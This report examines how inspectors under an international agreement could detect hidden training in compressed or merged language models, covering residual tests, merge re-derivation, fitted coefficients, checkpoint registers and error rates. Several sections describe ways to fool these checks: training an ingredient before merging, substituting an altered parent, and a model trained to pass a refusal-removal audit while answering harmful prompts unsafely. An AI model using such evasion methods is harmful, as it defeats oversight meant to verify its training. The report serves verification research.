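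The amount of training that could pass is large. Suppose merging alone moved the model a distance s from the best single candidate, and later fine-tuning moved it a distance f at right angles to that. If the tool measures residuals by length, the score is

1 − f / √(s² + f²)

A score of 0.4 then means that the fine-tuning's effect is three quarters as large as the merge's, and a score of 0.30 means that the two are almost equal. In the three-weight example, the merge with a later fine-tune would score about 0.8.

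An inspector needs a limit on the unexplained residual itself, based on what a merge with no hidden training would leave. For a plain weighted sum saved in BF16, rounding leaves a residual of about 0.15 per cent of the length of the weight vector, and no weight should be off by more than about half a rounding step. Even a later fine-tune as light as Nous-Hermes would leave a clearly larger residual. To use this limit, however, the inspector has to apply the full merge recipe. For NeuralPipe, the combined fit left a residual 22 per cent as large as the best single candidate's, probably because the fit used one pair of proportions for the whole model and the recipe had used many.

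DARE needs a different limit. If it keeps a share d of a task vector's entries and divides them by d to compensate, the random scatter it adds is

√((1 − d) / d)

times as long as the task vector. That is 0.82 times for Monarch-7B, which kept 60 per cent of the entries, and 3 times for a merge that kept 10 per cent. Any limit on length that allowed for this scatter would also allow a great deal of training. Bin Adil and Aamir suggest looking at the residual's shape as well, because DARE leaves more extreme values, which follow the ingredients' own deltas, and later supervised fine-tuning does not. They have not yet added such a test to their tool.

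DARE's arithmetic allows a stricter check. At each position, an ingredient contributes either its enlarged change or nothing, so merging three ingredients can produce at most 2³, or 8, different values. Suppose the enlarged and weighted changes at one position are +0.0010, +0.0004 and −0.0002. The merged weight could then differ from the base by −0.0002, 0, 0.0002, 0.0004, 0.0008, 0.0010, 0.0012 or 0.0014. A difference of 0.0006 would need another explanation. The check is weaker when there are many ingredients, since ten allow 1,024 values, or when the changes are smaller than a rounding step. An inspector who knows which entries the software deleted has only one value to check.

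### Repeating the merge

Re-derivation provides that information if the laboratory kept a good record of the merge. Arcee AI's *mergekit*, an open-source toolkit for merging language models, works from a short configuration file. The file specifies the method, the models, the base, the proportions, the density (the share of entries to keep), the number format for the arithmetic and how to build the tokenizer.

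The toolkit also writes a description of each merge, which the person who made the merge can publish. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) found that many merged models came from a few popular libraries, which typically document the parent models. Merges therefore tend to be better documented than the GGUF files in Liu and Tsai's census.

For methods that delete entries at random, the record must also include the random seed. The forum post *DARE random pruning bug* quotes a function from another merging library that picks the entries to keep at random. The function has no setting for a seed, so its choices depend on the state of the random number generator when it runs. Merge Crew, a group on Hugging Face, added a fixed seed to its example DARE-TIES configuration. With the wrong seed and a density of 0.6, the inspector would wrongly keep or delete 48 per cent of the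 entries in each task vector. The type of device may matter too, because a CPU and a GPU can produce different random numbers from the same seed, and mergekit runs on both.

The number format affects the result of a merge even when nothing is random. In the forum thread *Model merging leads to different output*, a user added a 32-bit LoRA update to a BF16 model and found that only about 10 per cent of the model's final internal values stayed the same. Someone replied that some loss of precision was inevitable. An inspector therefore has to know both the format the software used for the calculation and the format of the saved file.

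The declaration should also state the version of the merging software. A developer known as sometimesanotion reported that the recipes for two versions of a merged model called Lamarck had stopped working in newer releases of mergekit because of a bug in one merge method. An inspectorate would have to keep old releases to check merges made with them.

There is little direct evidence on whether merges are reproducible. Khan and colleagues averaged two models equally by two different routes through their software, using 32-bit arithmetic on an ordinary processor, and got the same weights both times. This is encouraging, but it was one simple merge in one computing environment. No one seems to have run a counterpart to Liu and Tsai's trial for merges by rebuilding published ones from their configurations and comparing the files.

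Plain merges should be easier to reproduce than quantized files. Each weight needs only a few multiplications and additions, and there is no search for a scale that could magnify a difference in the last digit. If two machines round differently, most weights should still match, and the others should usually differ by one rounding step. TIES is more sensitive, because a tiny difference can change whether an entry is large enough to keep, or which sign is chosen when the positive and negative totals are nearly equal. Such cases should be rare, and the inspector could check whether each one really was close.

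If the laboratory also compressed the merged model, the inspector would have to repeat the merge and then the compression. Otherwise, the rounding errors in a 4-bit file, which amount to 6 to 8 per cent of the weights' length, would hide most of the differences that the merge doesn't account for.

### Training inside an ingredient

The most important gap is that an exact match cannot reveal training done to an ingredient before the merge. Suppose the laboratory in the three-weight example had trained the change of (−0.2, 0.1, 0.1) into the first ingredient before merging. That ingredient's task vector would be (0.8, 0.1, 2.1), and the merge would move the base by (0.48, 0.46, 0.86). An inspector who repeated the merge with the declared ingredients would get the same numbers, so the residual would be zero. Re-deriving quantized files has the same limit, as Liu and Tsai acknowledge.

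Merging dilutes the change to 60 per cent of its size in this example, which raises the question of whether the training would still have much effect. Khan and colleagues tested this on their multiple-choice model, which has 421 million weights. They fine-tuned four specialists, each for a particular skill, such as ignoring misleading instructions in the text. They then merged the specialists and measured how much of each one's improvement remained:

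| Way of combining the four skills | Share of the improvement kept | Change in general accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the specialists | 52% | +1.7 points |
| Sum of the full task vectors | 42% | −9.0 points |
| TIES, usual settings | 64% | +1.5 points |
| One model fine-tuned on all the data | 116 to 120% | +0.3 to +0.9 points |

On average, merging preserved about half of what the specialists had learned, with a 95 per cent interval of 38 to 64 per cent. Replacing one specialist with a copy trained from another random seed moved the result by up to 8 points. No merge did as well as ordinary training on all the data. Khan and colleagues make no claim about larger models, but their results show that an ingredient's training can partly survive merging.

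An ingredient that the laboratory leaves out of its declaration produces a residual. Suppose the laboratory secretly adds a third model, with a task vector of (−1, 0.5, 0.5), at a weight of 0.2. This changes the merged model by (−0.2, 0.1, 0.1), exactly as the later fine-tune did in the first example, so the inspector can't tell from the residual which of the two happened. The inspector can still establish that the declaration is false, because either one contradicts it. If adding another known model to the fit makes the residual disappear, that model is probably the missing ingredient.

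Such a residual would often be large enough to detect. A fine-tune that changed a model by 6 per cent and entered a merge at a weight of 0.1 would shift the merged weights by 0.6 per cent of their length, about four times the error from BF16 rounding. A fine-tune as small as Abacus.AI's would cause a shift far smaller than the rounding error, so only an exact comparison could reveal it.

Declaring an ingredient accounts for the training it received, so the inspector has to establish where every ingredient came from. If an ingredient is a registered checkpoint, the inspector can compare it with the inspectorate's copy. If the laboratory trained it after registration, the inspector needs the kind of training record described earlier. If it is another merge, the inspector has to check each of its ingredients in the same way. Mergekit can run several merges in sequence, with later ones using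 the results of earlier ones. A merge of three models, each a merge of three others, has nine histories to check.

A laboratory might merge in a fine-tune that it downloaded from Hugging Face without knowing how the model was trained. If the model was publicly available before the agreement took effect, the inspector can at least rule out any training after that date. For a more recent model, the agreement would have to say whether the laboratory may use it without a training record. Allowing this would let a laboratory have an outside partner do the training and publish the result, while a ban would prevent laboratories from merging a large share of the world's open models.

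### Coefficients fitted to data

People often choose the proportions of a merge by scoring candidate merges on a test. Arcee AI's *Evolutionary Model Merging with MergeKit* describes a search that by default continues until it has scored more than 100 merges on chosen tasks, then saves the configuration of the best one. An inspector could repeat that final merge exactly and still not know whether the laboratory had searched for the proportions or guessed them.

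*Large-scale Model Merging via Recovery-aware Task Weighting* (2026) uses labelled examples more simply. It first makes an ordinary merge, then counts the examples that a specialist gets right and the merged model gets wrong. If there are 40 such examples out of 500, that specialist gets a weight of 0.08 in the next merge. The examples therefore affect the merged model's parameters, although the method uses them only to calculate this fraction.

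Other methods are much closer to training. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AdaMerging*, merged eight image classifiers and adjusted the proportions step by step using unlabelled test images. Their aim was to make the merged model's predictions more certain, which they measured by entropy:

H = −Σ p log p

where the sum covers the possible answers and p is the probability the model gives each one. With two possible answers, an even split has an entropy of 0.69, and a split of 95 to 5 has an entropy of 0.20. On the eight tasks, their method raised average accuracy to 80.1 per cent, from 69.1 per cent for task arithmetic with the best single coefficient. Joint training on all eight tasks reached 88.9 per cent.

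One version of the method fitted 8 coefficients, one per task vector, and another fitted 1,248, one for each layer of each task vector. The roughly 908 million numbers in the task vectors stayed fixed. A fit with so few free numbers may still teach a model a lot, so it may not be safe for a rule on training to ignore it.

An experiment with ordinary reinforcement learning casts doubt on this argument. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on school mathematics problems while allowing only 13 numbers (26 bytes) to change. Accuracy on new problems rose from 76 to 91 per cent. Supervised fine-tuning of the same 13 numbers raised it to only 83 per cent. Morris and colleagues suggest that a reward directly identifies which of the model's answers worked, while a worked example also contains much irrelevant detail.

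Some of the 15-point gain could come from differences in the test setup, because the same paper also lists a score of 88.2 per cent for the untrained model, taken from earlier work. However, the model's average score on six mathematics tests also rose, from 40.3 untrained to 50.1 with 13 trained numbers, compared with 55.2 after full fine-tuning. The model probably had much of the ability already, and a small adjustment was enough to bring it out.

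This is relevant to merging because the two methods have the same form:

new weights = old weights + v₁D₁ + v₂D₂ + …

The D's are fixed sets of weight changes, and only the v's are learned. Morris and colleagues built their D's from the model's own matrices and random numbers, whereas a fitted merge uses task vectors, which already contain trained skills. If a rule exempted any merge with fewer than, say, 2,000 fitted numbers, there would be no obvious reason for it to prohibit a training run that fits only 13.

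Researchers also have good reasons to fit more numbers. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) used merging to restore language skills to models that control robots. A method with one coefficient per layer succeeded in only 2.9 to 6.2 per cent of trials, while a finer merge fitted to the same objective succeeded in 88.1 to 93.3 per cent. As the coefficients become finer, the difference from fine-tuning shrinks:

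| What somebody fits | Numbers fitted |
|---|---|
| One coefficient for each of eight models | 8 |
| Reinforcement learning by Morris and colleagues | 13 |
| One coefficient per layer for each of eight models (AdaMerging) | 1,248 |
| Smallest ordinary LoRA for a model with 8 billion weights | about 3 million |
| One coefficient per matrix row, for three models shaped like Llama-2-7B | about 4 million |
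| Full fine-tune of Qwen2.5-7B | 7.6 billion |

A merge with one coefficient per row would have more adjustable parameters than a small LoRA. If every weight had its own coefficient, a fitted merge could produce almost any set of weights, so calling it a merge would mean very little.

Some merging methods include ordinary training. *SyMerge* (2024) fits merge coefficients and trains the model's final classification layer at the same time. In one test with image models, this raised accuracy from 84.6 per cent with the coefficients alone to 90.1 per cent. The trained layer would generally not be a mixture of the ingredients' layers, so an inspector who repeated the merge would find a residual there.

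AdaMerging seems to fit the draft treaty's definition of training, because it uses gradient steps to improve the coefficients that determine the final weights. The counting method is harder to classify, because it sets the proportions from data but doesn't search for the best ones. The treaty's compute thresholds would exempt most of these methods anyway. Fitting coefficients for a model with 70 billion weights on 100 million tokens would take about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than 0.5% of the level at which monitoring starts.

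An agreement that prohibited all further training of certain models would have to define training more carefully. The number of fitted values would be a poor criterion, because even 13 could have a large effect. A better criterion would be whether the laboratory used data or test scores to choose the values. If it did, the agreement should require it to declare the data, the method and the compute. The weights give only hints about how the laboratory chose the values. Proportions such as 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 look hand-picked, while a thousand different values with long decimals look fitted, but a laboratory could round fitted values or invent long ones. The inspector can check that the declared coefficients produce the observed model, but needs logs or monitoring to find out how the laboratory chose them.

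## Can the starting point and the error rates be trusted?

All of these methods compare the observed model with a parent, and so far the inspector has always had the right parent. In practice, even careful researchers sometimes pick the wrong file, and a laboratory with something to hide might supply a false one.

### A wrong parent in a public release

Altaf ran into this problem with OLMo 2 1B, whose developers publish their training data and some intermediate checkpoints. Altaf needed the model's parent to measure what supervised fine-tuning had changed. The main version of the released base model was the obvious choice, but its cosine similarity to the fine-tuned model was 0.00 over all 112 matrices, so the two did not start from the same random weights.

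The developers had also published checkpoints from three other training runs, in less prominent branches of the same release. The last checkpoint of the third run had a cosine of 0.995 with the fine-tuned model, and Altaf concluded that this checkpoint was the real parent. The model's documentation doesn't explain the mismatch, and Altaf has not confirmed the cause with the developers.

| Supposed parent | Cosine with the fine-tuned model | Stable rank of the delta, as a share of the maximum |
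|---|---|---|
| Main base release | 0.00 | 0.077 |
| Last checkpoint of the third run | 0.995 | 0.080 |
| Random noise, for comparison | | 0.336 |

An inspector who looked only at stable rank would have reported an ordinary fine-tune of the main release. The cosine reveals the error immediately and takes almost no compute, so Altaf recommends checking it before measuring anything else.

Cosine is less helpful when the wrong parent is a close relative of the right one. The first two runs, which the developers describe as exploratory, had a cosine of 0.991 with the fine-tuned model. By the earlier formula relating cosine and length, 0.991 corresponds to a delta of about 13.5 per cent of the weights' length, and 0.995 to about 10 per cent. If fine-tuning moved the weights at right angles to the difference between the runs, the runs differ by about 9 per cent of that length.

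If a laboratory honestly compressed the checkpoint from the third run, and the inspector compared the result with the checkpoint from the first, the inspector would find an unexplained change of about 9 per cent, as large as a typical instruction-tuning update. The change would probably also resemble a training update, since the two runs diverged through training.

Even test sets for these methods contain such errors. *AWM*, a method for recognising related models, came with a benchmark of 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs. *Spanner* (2026) used this benchmark to test a different method, which missed two of the related pairs. The benchmark's description gave the wrong parent for one of them. It listed a model with 1.5 billion weights as a fine-tune of Qwen2.5-7B, but the fine-tuned model's publisher names a different parent, also with 1.5 billion weights. One wrong label in 60 is an error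 of 1.7 per cent, which is already too high for measuring the very low error rates an inspectorate would want.

### A reference that somebody has altered

Hurtado (2026), in *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, tested an audit against both an honest mistake about the parent model and a deliberate deception. The audit checks whether a model's owner has removed its tendency to refuse harmful requests, usually by editing the weights along one direction. It combines two measurements, each of which needs a trusted reference model.

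One measure, E₁, is the share of the delta's squared size in its strongest direction, which equals 1 divided by the stable rank. The audit averages E₁ over a selection of matrices. An edit along a single direction gives a value near 1.

For the other measurement, the auditor runs harmful and harmless prompts through both models and, within each model, compares the average internal values along the refusal direction for the two kinds of prompt. If the average is 6 for harmful prompts and 1 for harmless ones, the gap is 5. The auditor then divides the suspect model's gap by the reference model's. A ratio near 1 means refusal is intact, and a ratio near 0 means it is gone.

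The audit still flagged an edited model after an honest mistake about its starting point. Hurtado compared an edited Qwen3 assistant model with the model from before instruction tuning, instead of with the unedited assistant model. E₁ fell from 1.0 to 0.77.

The audit failed when the reference was itself an edited model. In both cases Hurtado tried, the suspect and the reference had lost much the same thing, so there was little difference to find. The ratios of the gaps were 0.69 and 0.73, and the audit passed both. In the extreme case, the suspect model is its own reference, so the delta is zero and the ratio is exactly 1.

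An inspector looking for hidden training could expect less tolerance of honest mistakes than one looking for removed refusals, because removing refusals makes an unusually concentrated edit. The fall in E₁ to 0.77 implies that the instruction tuning added only about 0.3 times the edit's squared size, so the edit still dominated. A fine-tune of 2 per cent, compared with a sibling that differs by 9 per cent, would make up less than 5 per cent of the combined delta's squared size and would have no such dominant direction.

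However, this deception would work just as well against re-derivation. If a laboratory presented a further-trained version of A as the parent, the inspector would find an exact match, and so would need an independent record of what A was before the inspection.

### Registering checkpoints in advance

Hurtado proposes that the auditor accept only a reference whose hash the original publisher has signed, or whose training history secure hardware has certified, and refuse any that the owner nominates on the day. Hurtado also suggests auditing the declared parent itself, but has not tested this.

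An agreement between states could apply the same idea to every checkpoint. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper for MIRI, Cankaya lists rules that rival governments might adopt. One would require developers to report AI systems during and after training, and to commit all checkpoints and the intermediate training data to at least one independent body without revealing them.

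A commitment of this kind could work as follows:

1. When the laboratory saves a checkpoint, it computes the file's hash and sends it to the register.
2. The register records the hash and the date, and the laboratory keeps the file.
3. If an inspector later asks for the checkpoint, the laboratory has to produce a file with exactly that hash.

The register never needs to hold the weights, which a laboratory would be unwilling to give a rival state. In Cankaya's design, the laboratory opens its records inside a sealed facility at its own site. Computers trusted by each side and by a third party repeat the analysis separately, and no result leaves the facility until their outputs match. If the requested data are missing or don't match the hash, the laboratory fails the check outright. Someone hiding a violation would also have to anticipate the software that inspectors might later use on old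 commitments.

A matching hash proves that this exact file existed by the recorded date. If an agreement takes effect on 1 June and the register received the hash of checkpoint A on 1 May, A can't contain any training from June onwards. If the inspector then re-derives B exactly from A, B contains none either, except what entered through the calibration data or other declared inputs. This is probably the strongest conclusion available from stored files, and it needs both the dated hash and the exact match.

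The hash doesn't show how the laboratory made the file, so a laboratory could register a checkpoint the day after an illegal training run. The hash also doesn't show that the file is the model the laboratory uses.

The register would also need to require each entry to name the model, its own parent and its purpose from the start. Otherwise, a laboratory could register several versions of a model and decide later which to call the parent. Each entry should also identify one exact file, because a hash changes with the number format. The real parent of the OLMo 2 model is in a 32-bit format, so a BF16 copy of the same checkpoint would have a different hash.

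For older models, public websites provide a partial substitute. Altaf could identify each OLMo 2 checkpoint by its Hugging Face revision code, which refers to an exact version. Nothing similar exists for a private model that nobody registered at the time.

### The Pangu dispute

Even with the right parent model, an inspector has to know how often a method gets the wrong answer. In the dispute over Huawei's Pangu model, for example, people argued about a score without agreeing on what it should be compared with.

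Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, based their accusation on an average correlation of 0.927 between Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The correlations for the four types of attention matrix were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973.

Huawei's lab replied the next day that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", as Reuters reported in *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). The Decoder noted that an archived copy of the deleted analysis was still available.

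Even unrelated models tend to have correlations well above zero. Most correlations among the twelve models that Yoon and colleagues compared were between 0.3 and 0.7, perhaps because the spread of the weights changes from layer to layer in a broadly similar way in many models. Pangu's score of 0.927 still stands out, but it is less remarkable than it would be against a baseline of zero.

The result also depends on which models are chosen as the background. Within the Qwen family, correlations ranged from 0.4 to 0.9. Pangu's average is just above that range, and one of its four correlations, 0.867, is inside it. The twelve models give only 66 pairs, and each model appears in eleven of them, so one unusual model could affect much of the comparison.

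Bin Adil and Aamir concluded that scores are unconvincing without context, so their tool prints the scores of unrelated pairs next to every result. Cisco's *Models Don't Have Passports* also provides a baseline. Qwen models made up 21.7 per cent of the closest matches to NVIDIA's Nemotron models, compared with 14.9 per cent across Cisco's whole catalogue. For the Nemotron models with documented Qwen ancestry, the rate was 28.1 per cent. Cisco warns that similarity can also come from shared designs, training data or teacher models.

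An inspector needs to know what residuals compression alone leaves when laboratories use the same recipe on different machines. Unrelated models are the wrong baseline for an inspection because the laboratory has already declared that its models are related.

Liu and Tsai come closest to providing this, but they calibrated their whole-model rule on only five pairs of environments. They set the threshold at the largest honest value among the five, so the rule could not raise a false alarm on those pairs. It also raised no alarm on one published file they had kept aside. If a sixth honest pair is like the other five, it still has a one in six chance of having the largest value and triggering an alarm.

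The same reasoning suggests a way to set the false-alarm rate in advance. *Independence Tests for Language Models* does this when testing whether two models began from separate random weights. It makes altered copies of one model, each just as likely as the original if the two models were independent, and measures how similar each copy is to the other model. It then ranks the real pair's similarity among these results. If the two models were independent, the real pair would rank above all 999 copies only one time in a thousand.

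That test would flag every honest compression, because a compressed copy is not independent of its parent. But an inspector could adapt it by compressing the registered parent 999 times, with different permitted machines, software versions and samples of calibration data. If the inspector flagged B only when it differed from the parent in a way that none of the 999 honest copies did, the chance of flagging an honest B would be about one in a thousand. This assumes that the laboratory's own setup was a typical draw from the same range of setups. The compressions would take little computing for small models, though nobody seems to have tried this.

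### What zero errors in 107 pairs can show

Bin Adil and Aamir found no false matches among 107 unrelated pairs. It would be easy to read this as a false-alarm rate of zero, but a method with a low error rate will often get through a short test without an error. If the true rate is p and the pairs are independent, the probability of no errors is

(1 − p)¹⁰⁷

If the true rate were 2.8 per cent, the chance of this result would be about 5 per cent. By the usual 95 per cent standard, the result therefore rules out rates much above 2.8 per cent, but not lower ones. Dividing 3 by the number of clean tests gives approximately the same limit.

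The pairs were also not really independent, because Bin Adil and Aamir scored the same thirteen models against every candidate parent from another family and compared the candidate parents with one another. They left out wrong parents from the same family, such as a later version of Mistral-7B, because those are related to the models. That was reasonable for their purpose, but it excluded the mistakes that would be easiest to make in an inspection.

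More importantly, the 107 pairs test whether the tool mistakes unrelated models for relatives, not how often it would mistake an honest compression for hidden training. The thirteen related models are somewhat more relevant, because all had been through some kind of training and the tool labelled one a quantized copy. One error in thirteen is consistent with a true error rate anywhere from about 0.2 to 36 per cent. Bin Adil and Aamir say their perfect score should be read only as "no errors at this scale".

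### Ten thousand declared compressions

A false-alarm rate of 2.8 per cent may sound acceptable, but it becomes a serious problem when violations are rare. Suppose laboratories declare 10,000 compressions, of which 100 conceal training. Suppose also that a test catches 90 per cent of the violators and wrongly flags 2.8 per cent of the honest files:

| | Flagged | Cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 100 files with hidden training | 90 | 10 |
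| 9,900 honest files | about 277 | about 9,623 |

Only about a quarter of the 367 flagged files contain hidden training. If 10 files contained hidden training instead of 100, the test would catch 9 of them and also flag about 280 files without it, so 97 per cent of the alarms would be false.

These rates are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for hidden training. Hurtado's audit shows how much worse a test can do when honest cases resemble violations. It caught 53 of 57 models without refusals, but also flagged 5 of 37 harmless ones, including 2 of the 9 merges. At that rate, it would flag more than 1,300 of the 9,900 honest files.

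The number of clean tests needed for a low false-alarm rate is large:

| Honest cases tested without a false alarm | Highest rate still plausible | False alarms among 9,900 honest files at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | about 4,460 |
| 107 | 2.8% | about 277 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | about 30 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | about 3 |

Re-derivation could resolve many of the false alarms. In Liu and Tsai's trial, the researchers reproduced seven of eight published files exactly on one type of machine once they had the full recipe. If the same share of laboratories' files could be reproduced, about 35 of the 277 honest files would remain under suspicion, alongside the 90 real violators. Eight files from one publisher are a weak basis for this estimate, but they suggest that a follow-up check could reduce the suspect files to a manageable number.

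Starting with re-derivation would be better still. A file with hidden training can't match, so none of the 100 violators would be cleared. But about 1,240 files without hidden training would also fail to match, and the inspector would have to ask for more information about each one. A statistical test could then help the inspector decide which cases to investigate first. The 10 violators it missed would stay on the unexplained list instead of being cleared.

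Cankaya is especially concerned that inspectors can't tell from a mismatch whether it came from cheating, a hardware fault or a software error. Cankaya expects the agreement to "quickly collapse under false positives" if inspectors treat every fault as a violation, but accepting every excuse would make cheating less risky.

The working paper describes deterrence with a simple condition:

probability of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain from cheating

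If a state would lose twenty times as much by being caught as it could gain by cheating, even a 10 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter it. But a state that can plausibly blame a malfunction may avoid most of that loss, and the same chance of detection might then no longer deter it. Cankaya therefore wants both sides to learn in advance which faults are common, and to agree on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that end in a clear finding of either error or malice.

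### The missing benchmark

To measure the relevant error rates, researchers would need compressed and merged models without hidden fine-tuning, and otherwise identical models with it. No published benchmark seems to contain both.

The nearest model for how to match the cases comes from research on backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers. *SilentCall* (2026) compares each suspect model with a control trained by the same recipe on the same data without the harmful half. At both model sizes tested, the harmful version had moved further from the parent, even after the same number of training steps. Existing test sets cover other parts of the problem:

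| Source | Honest or ordinary cases | Cases to detect | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AWM* | 90 unrelated pairs | 60 related pairs | Are two models related? |
| Bin Adil and Aamir | 107 unrelated pairs | 13 models with known parents | Are two models related? |
| Liu and Tsai | Quantized files rebuilt in different environments | The same files with random one-step edits | Has somebody altered a quantized file? |
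| Hurtado | 28 fine-tuned models and 9 merges | 57 models without refusals | Has somebody removed refusals? |
| *SilentCall* | Fine-tunes on harmless data | Matching fine-tunes with harmful data added | Has somebody added a backdoor? |

Liu and Tsai's set is the most relevant because it includes files that were only quantized, as well as differences between machines. But its altered files were made with random edits instead of real training. Hurtado's set contains no quantized files.

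A suitable benchmark would start with parent models from several families whose complete history is known. For each parent, researchers would produce honest files using many compression and merging recipes, software versions, machines and calibration samples. They would then train copies of that parent and put them through the same operations. Each honest file would have a counterpart that differed only in the training, so a detector couldn't succeed by recognising an unusual recipe.

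The training should range from updates as small as Abacus.AI's to ordinary instruction tuning, and include both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. For each run, the researchers should record the compute used and whether the final model improved. An inspectorate could then see whether a method misses only trivial changes or also misses runs above an agreement's threshold. For merges, some runs should train an ingredient model before the merge and others should train the merged model.

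Compression methods that involve training, such as quantization-aware distillation, need their own category in the benchmark, because whether they count as violations depends on the agreement. The benchmark should also contain wrong siblings, altered parents and incomplete declarations, since inspectors will encounter all three. It should count "unexplained" as a separate result, so that a method can abstain instead of having to classify a model as compliant or in violation.

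Some of the test cases should come from a separate team that knows how the detectors work and tries to get past them. Hurtado trained one small model to pass the refusal audit, and it passed while giving unsafe answers to all 20 harmful prompts in the final test. A benchmark made only of careless violations would have missed this weakness. The organisers should keep the adversarial cases private and test each method on model families that its designers did not use to set the thresholds.

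A method would have to pass about 3,000 independent honest cases without an error to show a false-alarm rate below 0.1 per cent. Three thousand files made from ten parents would not be enough, because a method tends to be right or wrong about files from the same parent together. Estimating the detection rate takes fewer cases. If a method caught 90 out of 100 disguised runs of one kind, its true detection rate for that kind would probably be between about 82 and 95 per cent.

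A first version would need little computing. Altaf's supervised fine-tunes of models with about half a billion weights or fewer each took between 1.3 and 3.7 hours on a single graphics card with 6 gigabytes of memory. A hundred such runs would take one card roughly one to two weeks, and plain quantization of models this small adds little time. Results from small models might not hold for the largest ones, which are trained and compressed differently, so an inspectorate would eventually need laboratories to contribute larger test cases.
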